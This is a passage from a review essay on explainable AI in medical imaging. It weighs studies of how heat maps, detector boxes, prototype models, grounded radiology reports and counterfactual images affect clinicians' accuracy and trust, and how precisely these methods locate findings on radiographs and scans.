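None of these experiments isolates the effect of precision. To do that, researchers would have to show two groups of doctors the same radiographs and scores, but give one group sharp maps and the other blurred versions of them. They would also need enough wrong outputs to see whether sharp maps make errors easier to catch or more convincing.

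### When heat maps and marks helped

Gaube and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, tested marks showing the location of the problem on chest radiographs. The participants were 117 internal and emergency medicine physicians and 106 radiologists, and each reviewed eight cases with correct advice. The marks improved the non-radiologists' diagnoses but had no significant effect on the radiologists' diagnoses. This would make sense if the non-radiologists could recognize an abnormality but needed help finding it. Because the advice was always correct, the study did not test the main risk of marks, which is that a wrong one could mislead the clinician.

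Experienced readers can benefit from heat maps too. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) randomly assigned radiologists to see either a classifier's score or the score with a heat map while they looked for lung lesions on 50 chest radiographs. The 5,650 assessments correspond to 113 radiologists reading every radiograph. The group with heat maps did better. Because the comparison was randomized, this is some of the best evidence in favour of heat maps. However, the radiologists only had to say whether a lesion was visible, so the study doesn't show whether they were looking at the right spot.

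*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an even more favourable result. Three radiologists assessed 912 CT images. With Grad-CAM, their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and their reading time fell by about 25%. These maps were much more precise than those in the chest radiograph studies, with an average IoU of 0.72 and a hit rate of 0.91. They missed a few lesions or marked them too faintly, and most of these lesions were under 3 mm or had low contrast.

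But the radiologists always read the images without the maps first. They may have been faster and more accurate the second time because they had already seen the images. A fair test would have half the radiologists start with the maps, or leave several weeks between the readings, as the FDA recommends.

### When a heat map made readers worse

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays. Participants said whether X-rays of arms and hands showed an abnormality, then answered again after seeing a Grad-CAM map, and a third time after seeing the classifier's answer with its percentage confidence. Each participant got three examinations from a set of 21. The classifier had judged only 12 of the 21 correctly.

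On examinations with an abnormality, accuracy fell from about 66% to 58% after participants saw the heat map, a statistically significant drop, and then rose to 72% after they saw the classifier's answer. (A table in the article gives 63%, 59% and 70% instead.) Over all examinations, accuracy barely changed after the heat map, from 52.2% to 52.8%. Students changed their minds after seeing a heat map in 23.5% of cases, compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers.

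The later improvement doesn't prove that a written answer is better than a map. With the heat map, participants judged one image at a time, but the classifier's written answer applied to the whole examination. A fracture may be visible from only one angle, so someone who correctly saw nothing in another view could be counted as wrong. Participants had also seen all the images by the time they got the written answer. The fall after the heat map is harder to dismiss, because participants judged the same single images before and after seeing the map.

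About 43% of the participants also used a mobile phone, and the classifier performed much worse on these images than in its original tests. A good classifier and a proper screen might have produced a different result. But classifiers can also perform badly on a hospital's own patients, and in this study the heat map did not stop the classifier's errors from misleading readers. When the classifier was wrong, readers' accuracy fell from 62.3% to 58.8% after they saw the map and to 57.5% after they saw the written answer.

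A map can also lead doctors to reject a correct answer. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a system tested with eight radiologists. In one case, the system correctly classified a lesion as malignant, but seven of the eight thought its heat map focused on the wrong region. Seven also kept their original diagnosis of benign, and one, a senior radiologist, changed it to malignant. This was a single case chosen to illustrate disagreement, and the radiologists might have rejected the answer even without a map. But a doctor who follows the usual advice to distrust a misplaced highlight could miss a cancer this way.

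Marks on a scan make some errors easier to catch than others. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* describes interviews with radiologists who used several kinds of explanation while working out how far a cancer had spread. One kind let them check individual lesions and notice when the software had got one wrong, but it did not let them check how the software had combined the lesions into an overall stage. Even precise marks on each lesion can leave that step hidden.

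### Trust is not accuracy

Many studies test whether doctors trust a classifier more when it comes with an explanation. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) screened 778 articles and found ten that measured this with practising clinicians. Explanations increased trust in five studies, had no significant effect in three, and could either raise or lower it in the other two. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias, and some used tables of patient data instead of images.

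Higher trust in a classifier is useful only when its outputs are correct. Suppose a classifier is right for 80 of 100 patients, and a doctor working alone is right for 75. If a heat map leads the doctor to accept every output, accuracy rises to 80%, but the doctor accepts all 20 errors. If the same classifier is right for only 50 of 100 patients at a new hospital, accepting every output lowers accuracy to 50%. Doctors at both hospitals could still report equally high trust on a questionnaire.

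Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a study in which 41 physicians and pharmacists were more inclined to accept chemotherapy recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify the incorrect ones. In related interviews, some clinicians skipped explanations or used them only to confirm what they already thought. A doctor who uses a heat map only for confirmation will notice a highlight on the expected nodule but may ignore one on the shoulder.

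Trust can also change for reasons unrelated to a map's precision. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* compared the reasons that clinicians and an AI system gave for the same diagnosis. When the two agreed on the diagnosis, clinicians trusted the system only slightly more if its reasons overlapped with theirs (correlation 0.087). In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, most of the 26 medical experts preferred Grad-CAM to LIME but were neutral about whether the maps had increased their trust.

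Low trust is sometimes justified. In the study by Rainey and colleagues, average trust on a scale from 0 to 5 fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers. They were right to trust the classifier less, since it was wrong on nine of the 21 examinations. But the radiologists who distrusted the muscle disease classifier of Abbaspour Onari and colleagues could have rejected many correct diagnoses, because that model was usually right.

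## Can other methods supply the missing precision?

An ordinary saliency map comes from a classifier that was never trained to locate findings. The most direct remedy is to train a network on radiologists' markings. A detector learns to draw a box around each finding, and a segmentation model learns which pixels lie inside its outline. Arun and colleagues trained one network of each kind, and both located disease better than any of the eight saliency methods they tested. However, these networks also differed from the classifiers in design, so the markings may not explain all of the improvement.

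### The same network with and without boxes

Shovo, Paul and Fayyad (2026), in *APED-CXR*, made a fairer comparison by training one design of network on chest radiographs both with and without boxes. The network has a grid of 64 by 64 cells for each of six findings. On a film 430 mm high, each cell is about 6.7 mm across, compared with 35 by 43 mm for the DenseNet-121 described earlier. The network calculates the score *z* from the values *A*(*p*) of the *n* cells:

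*z* = log [ (1/*n*) Σₚ exp(*A*(*p*)) ]

Unlike plain averaging, this formula distinguishes sharp maps from diffuse ones. The 2 by 2 maps (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both average 1, but the formula gives the first a score of 2.67 and the second a score of 1.

The radiographs came from PadChest, a Spanish collection of more than 160,000. Radiologists have drawn boxes for only 4,555 of its studies, a subset called PadChest-GR. Shovo and colleagues trained on 3,185 of these. They counted a predicted box as correct if its IoU with a radiologist's box was at least 0.5. Missed findings and false boxes both lower the F1 score in the table.

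| Training | F1 for boxes | AUROC for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Image-level labels only | 0.140 | 0.812 |
| Labels and radiologists' boxes | 0.284 | 0.809 |
| The same, with feedback from a larger model | 0.338 | 0.815 |

The test set had 402 reference boxes. If the network also drew 402 boxes, these F1 scores would mean that 56, 114 and 136 of them were correct. The radiologists' boxes doubled the localization score but barely changed how well the network recognized the findings. The first row also shows that a fine grid is not enough for precise localization, because the cells were already small when the network had only image-level labels.

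The feedback in the last row came from MedGemma, a model that handles both images and text. During training, it received the radiograph, the written report and a box proposed by the network, and estimated whether the box captured the finding. The finished network needs only the radiograph. This method helps when few annotations are available, but two thirds of the boxes would still be wrong in the example above. The test images also came from the hospital that supplied the training images, and the six findings did not include nodules.

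The network computes its score directly from its map, so the map is not a separate prediction. The map may still be unfaithful at fine scale, because each cell also contains information from the surrounding film. Training a map to fall on the disease doesn't fix this, as the experiment on brain tumours suggested. Shovo and colleagues themselves caution that matching a box does not show that a map is faithful.

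Ordinary detectors can do badly when annotations are scarce, and a few thousand annotated films contain very few examples of each rare finding. In *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding*, Zhang, Chandra and Nicolson (2025) trained two standard detectors on about 3,900 radiographs from PadChest-GR and MS-CXR, a smaller US collection. They counted a result as correct only if the detector drew the right number of boxes and each had an IoU of at least 0.5. Faster R-CNN, a convolutional detector, was correct for 31% of the test phrases from MS-CXR, which has eight types of finding, but only 17% from PadChest-GR, which has 154. DETR, a transformer, was correct for 1% and 7% respectively.

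### Networks that classify one square at a time

Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *MedicalPatchNet*, used no boxes and instead restricted how the classifier combines information. Their software cuts a radiograph into 64 squares, runs the same network on each square separately, and averages the results:

*z* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*₆₄)/64

Each of the map's 64 values depends only on the image inside its own square, unlike the values in a class activation map. A chest drain in one square cannot raise the value of another, so the map shows exactly how much each square contributed.

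This restriction reduced accuracy only slightly. Over the ten CheXlocalize findings, the AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for the same kind of network applied to the whole image. The table lists hit rates for some of the findings.

| Finding | MedicalPatchNet | Grad-CAM | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung lesion | 0.564 | 0.216 | 0.850 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.794 | 0.195 | 1.000 |
| Tubes, lines and pacemakers | 0.668 | 0.272 | 0.933 |
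| Enlarged heart | 0.269 | 0.376 | 0.972 |
| Average of all ten | 0.485 | 0.376 | 0.814 |

The gain for tubes, lines and pacemakers is the most reliable, because the confidence intervals are narrow and far apart. There were few lung lesions and pneumothoraces, and the interval for lung lesions runs from 0.267 to 0.824. When the classifier was correct, Grad-CAM overlapped better with the outlines than MedicalPatchNet did, with an IoU of 0.227 against 0.164. MedicalPatchNet is therefore better than Grad-CAM at pointing to some findings, but not at showing their extent.

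Each square is about 44 mm wide on a film 350 mm across, so a single map is no finer than Grad-CAM's. The software can refine the map by shifting the image slightly, repeating the calculation and averaging the results. Shifting by one pixel at a time takes 4,096 runs. But the refined map no longer accounts exactly for the original score, because the shifted squares did not contribute to that score.

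The design is most useful for auditing. In one false alarm for pneumothorax, the map traced the course of a chest drain, which showed that the classifier had used a shortcut. The design can't reveal what the network recognized within a square, or expose a shortcut that affects every square equally, such as a particular scanner's image processing. It is also unsuitable for diagnoses that depend on comparing distant parts of the chest.

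Other networks that learn from image-level labels still need some boxes to produce a usable mark. *CLARiTy* (2025) describes a vision transformer that outperformed earlier methods most clearly on nodules and masses. The developers fitted five settings for each finding on a separate set of images to turn its heat maps into boxes.

### The Medical Slice Transformer

Finding the right slice is a large part of the problem on 3D scans. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues, 2025) uses DINOv2, a 2D network trained on unlabeled photographs. DINOv2 turns each slice into a list of numbers, and a small transformer combines the lists to make a diagnosis. The saliency map is the attention given to each slice multiplied by the attention given to each patch within it.

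They compared these maps with Grad-CAM maps from a 3D convolutional network. A radiologist with five years of experience judged 50 maps of each type of scan without knowing which network had produced them. The table shows how many maps highlighted the correct slice and how many pointed to the core of the lesion.

| Scan | Correct slice, 3D network | Correct slice, transformer | Lesion core, 3D network | Lesion core, transformer |
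|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 23 | 40 | 0 | 26 |
| Chest CT | 14 | 49 | 0 | 28 |
| Knee MRI | 0 | 47 | 0 | 3 |
| Total of 150 | 37 | 136 | 0 | 57 |

The improvement is large, but the chest CT result is probably too favourable because the researchers had cropped each scan to a block centred on the nodule. A map that always marked the middle would have done very well. The transformer did not receive the slice numbers, which makes it less likely that it was just selecting the middle slice, but it could still have marked locations near the middle of each slice. The cropping also required radiologists' outlines, although the network trained only on diagnoses. The breast scans were not centred on the lesion, so their result of 26 correct maps out of 50 is a better estimate of the method's accuracy.

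The knee result shows that a map can find the correct slice without locating the tear within it. Finding the slice saves the radiologist some scrolling, but in 47 of 50 cases the map did not highlight the core of the meniscus tear. The 3D network also classified knee scans poorly, with an AUROC of 0.69 against the transformer's 0.85, so some of its bad maps may have accurately shown what a poor model was relying on.

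Müller-Franzes and colleagues present attention as a more direct explanation than Grad-CAM, since the network uses it to calculate the diagnosis. But a patch can receive high attention without having much effect on the output, and they did not test the maps by removing patches. Their results support the claim that these maps locate lesions better than Grad-CAM does, but not that they are more faithful.

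### Prototypes and named concepts

A prototype model learns a set of typical image patches for each class and compares every region of a new image with them. If sim(*p*, *j*) is the similarity between region *p* and prototype *j*, a simple version calculates

*z* = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ maxₚ sim(*p*, *j*)

where *w*ⱼ is the weight of prototype *j*. The doctor can see both the matching region and the typical patch it resembles, which in principle shows what the evidence was as well as where it lay.

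Such models can be difficult to train. Wienholt and colleagues trained two well-known ones, ProtoPNet and PIPNet, on chest radiographs using the default settings. ProtoPNet performed close to chance, and PIPNet gave meaningful predictions for only a few of the 14 labels. Better tuning might have helped.

Results on retinal photographs are more encouraging. *Look at What Matters* describes prototypes trained only on grades of diabetic eye disease. On two datasets not used for training, they located microaneurysms with an average precision (the AUPRC defined earlier) of about 0.42 and 0.61. A random map would score close to zero for such tiny lesions. This is good evidence that a network can learn to locate very small lesions from image-level labels.

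Someone still has to find out what each prototype represents. When the paper compared five prototype designs, it used experts' lesion markings to select the prototype that located lesions best. A hospital without such markings wouldn't know which prototype to display. *PiPViT* (2025), which also describes prototypes for retinal images, notes that the pictures such models produce do not always match signs that doctors recognize. A doctor may therefore see that two patches are similar without knowing which similarity the network used.

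Concept models explain a diagnosis with named features instead of examples. For a lung nodule, the network might first estimate how likely it is to have a spiculated edge or central calcium, and then calculate the chance of cancer from those estimates alone. This addresses the complaint that a heat map doesn't show what the evidence was. However, experts must label each feature in the training images. A feature's name can also be misleading, because a network might learn to estimate "spiculation" from the nodule's size if large nodules in the training data usually had spiculated edges.

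Developers should therefore test the features as well as the diagnosis. *FunnyNodules* (2025), which presents a dataset for evaluating explanations, separately measures whether the selected prototype has the correct attribute and whether the diagnosis calculated from the prototypes is correct. A model that passes only the second test may have reached the right diagnosis with the wrong explanation.

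### Reports that link each sentence to a box

Models that write radiology reports can also mark the findings they describe. *MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) introduced this task as grounded reporting. Its model writes one sentence per finding and adds one or more boxes if the finding has a definite location. It defines each box by two opposite corners, whose coordinates it picks from 100 horizontal and 100 vertical positions in its vocabulary. On the 350 by 430 mm film, one step is 3.5 by 4.3 mm, so rounding moves an edge by at most about 2 mm.

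The actual errors are much larger. To score a report, Bannur and colleagues used a language model to check whether the radiologist's report supported each sentence. They counted a sentence's boxes as correct if at least half of their area lay inside the radiologist's boxes. On PadChest-GR, 80% of the supported sentences with boxes had correct ones. But only 37% of all sentences with boxes were both supported and correctly located, which implies that the radiologist's report supported only about 46% of them.

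This rule is lenient towards boxes that are too small, whereas IoU is stricter. *CURE* (Messina, Villa and colleagues, 2026) gave phrases from reports to its own model and MAIRA-2, and measured how well the models' boxes matched those drawn by radiologists.

| Test collection | Average IoU, MAIRA-2 | Average IoU, CURE |
|---|---|---|
| MS-CXR | 0.495 | 0.552 |
| PadChest-GR | 0.280 | 0.453 |
| VinDr-CXR | 0.161 | 0.243 |

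CURE did better on all three collections, and *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (2026) still describes its localization as state of the art. *Scalable Training of Spatially Grounded 2D Vision-Language Models for Radiology* (2026) reports a similar IoU, about 0.44, for another model on its own test images. Neither MAIRA-2 nor CURE was trained on VinDr-CXR images, so the last row is probably the best guide to what a new hospital could expect. These models had an advantage over a saliency map in this test because the phrase they were given named the finding and sometimes the side it was on.

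Grounded reports require a lot of annotation. MAIRA-2 trained on 72,226 reports with boxes, most of them from a private US collection. PadChest-GR is public but comes from a single Spanish hospital. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) reports that it covers 4,459 patients. Zhang and colleagues reduced the annotation needed with MedGrounder, a model that adds boxes to sentences someone else has written. They trained it first on automatically generated boxes around parts of the anatomy, then on about 7,300 phrases that radiologists had matched to boxes. On PadChest-GR, it did slightly better than MAIRA-2 on a score that counts a box as correct if its centre lies inside the radiologist's box (79.6 against 75.1 out of 100).

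MedGrounder's accuracy on MS-CXR varied greatly between findings. By the strict rule that Zhang and colleagues applied to detectors, it was correct for 100% of enlarged hearts, 39% of pneumothoraces and 17% of vaguely described lung opacities. For nodules and rib fractures, which can occur in many places, it tended to draw several low-confidence boxes. Training on boxes therefore doesn't remove the difference in accuracy between large, predictable findings and small ones.

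Training on more boxes doesn't always help either. When Zhang and colleagues added PadChest-GR to the MS-CXR training data, accuracy on the MS-CXR effusions fell from 50% to 14%. The average centre of the effusion boxes differed between the two datasets by almost 9% of the image size, or at least 30 mm on the film. Zhang and colleagues blame different annotation habits, though the patients may also have differed in which side was affected.

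#### Does the box explain the sentence?

MAIRA-2 writes each sentence before its boxes, so the boxes can't be the reason it wrote that sentence. MedGrounder is completely separate from whatever wrote the sentence, and would draw the same box whether that was a radiologist or a computer. In both cases the box is a second prediction, of where the described finding would be if the sentence were true.

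A well-placed box can therefore accompany a false statement. Messina and colleagues show a radiograph on which MAIRA-2 roughly located the left collarbone but reported a fracture that was not there. The box would help a radiologist check the bone and reject the statement, but a less experienced reader might take the box as confirmation of the fracture.

Detailed wording is not evidence that a model used the image. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave four models the same radiograph of a pneumothorax. Two described the edge of the collapsed lung, and the other two denied the pneumothorax in equally fluent anatomical language. The paper tests whether a model relies on the image by swapping in a radiograph from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. A model that uses the image should change its answer after the swap, but not when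 the original image is only slightly altered. Judging by its title, *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) addresses the same problem. Developers could also apply the swap to grounded reports and check whether the boxes move.

### Changing the image instead of marking it

A counterfactual image shows how a scan would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer. In the usual approach, the software looks for an altered image *x*′ that

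minimises distance(*x*, *x*′), subject to *f*(*x*′) < *t*

where *x* is the original scan, *f* is the classifier's score and *t* is its threshold. A generative network keeps the altered image looking like a real scan. Subtracting one image from the other gives a map of the changes, which has no coarse grid, although the generator's own resolution limits it.

Counterfactual images can show some things that no heat map can, such as whether a classifier relied on a nodule's size or its density. Making them doesn't require radiologists to draw boxes, but training a generator to change one property at a time takes many images and usually labels for that property.

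The generator can also introduce changes of its own. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out that an altered image may reflect patterns the generator learned as well as those the classifier learned, and that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation. Suppose a generator removes a pneumothorax and the chest drain with it, because the two usually occurred together in its training images. If the classifier's score falls, the researcher can't tell which change was responsible without putting the drain back and running the classifier again.

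*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) presents RadCF, a generator trained to show how the same patient would have looked under different circumstances. The paper tests RadCF on three collections of chest radiographs and reports that its images can reveal and reduce a classifier's use of shortcuts. These results support using counterfactuals to audit classifiers, but they don't show that counterfactuals can locate disease. RadCF works on a compressed version of the image, so it may not accurately change details as small as a 6 mm nodule.

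A counterfactual is an experiment on the classifier, so it gives better evidence than a box does of why the classifier gave its score. But it shows only that a particular change is enough to alter the score. The classifier may also have used other features, and a different change might have had the same effect.

### Is a checked location enough?

Suppose a classifier gives a film a high nodule score because of the lead marker in the corner, and a separate detector draws a box around a real nodule. Critics of combining the two can object that the box doesn't show why the classifier gave that score. The hospital could even be worse off than with Grad-CAM, because the box would be in the right place no matter how bad the classifier was, and doctors would naturally assume the score was based on the boxed area.

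Defenders can reply, as they can for saliency maps that direct attention, that a doctor can judge the marked place without knowing the classifier's reasons. *CXReasonAgent* (2026) argues that software should show its diagnostic evidence on the image so that doctors can verify it. Developers can also test boxes against radiologists' markings for thousands of patients, but they have no reference standard for a classifier's reasons.

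The reply is convincing when the doctor can recognize the finding once someone points to it. It is much weaker when the classifier reports a nodule and the detector finds none. The doctor then has two conflicting predictions and no marked location to check. Knowing why the classifier gave a high score would help the doctor decide between them.

One solution is to drop the classifier and flag a film only if the detector draws a box. The flag and the location then can't contradict each other, and the doctor gets a definite claim that there is an abnormality inside the box. The detector could still learn a shortcut, such as drawing a box at the top of the lung whenever a chest drain is visible. To test for this, an auditor would have to remove the drain from the image and see whether the box disappears.

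Software meant only to warn doctors about unreliable outputs may not need to mark a location. It could instead display an estimate of its own uncertainty, although the classifiers' confidence predicted errors only modestly well in tests by Chapagai and colleagues. MedGrounder gives a confidence for each box and draws no box if the confidence is too low. It correctly drew no box for about 90% of the PadChest-GR phrases that had no location to mark.

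That figure is a poor measure of its value as a warning, because many of those phrases were statements such as "No pneumothorax", which a model can recognize from the wording alone. A better test would give the model false sentences, such as one describing a nodule in a healthy lung, and measure how often it drew no box.
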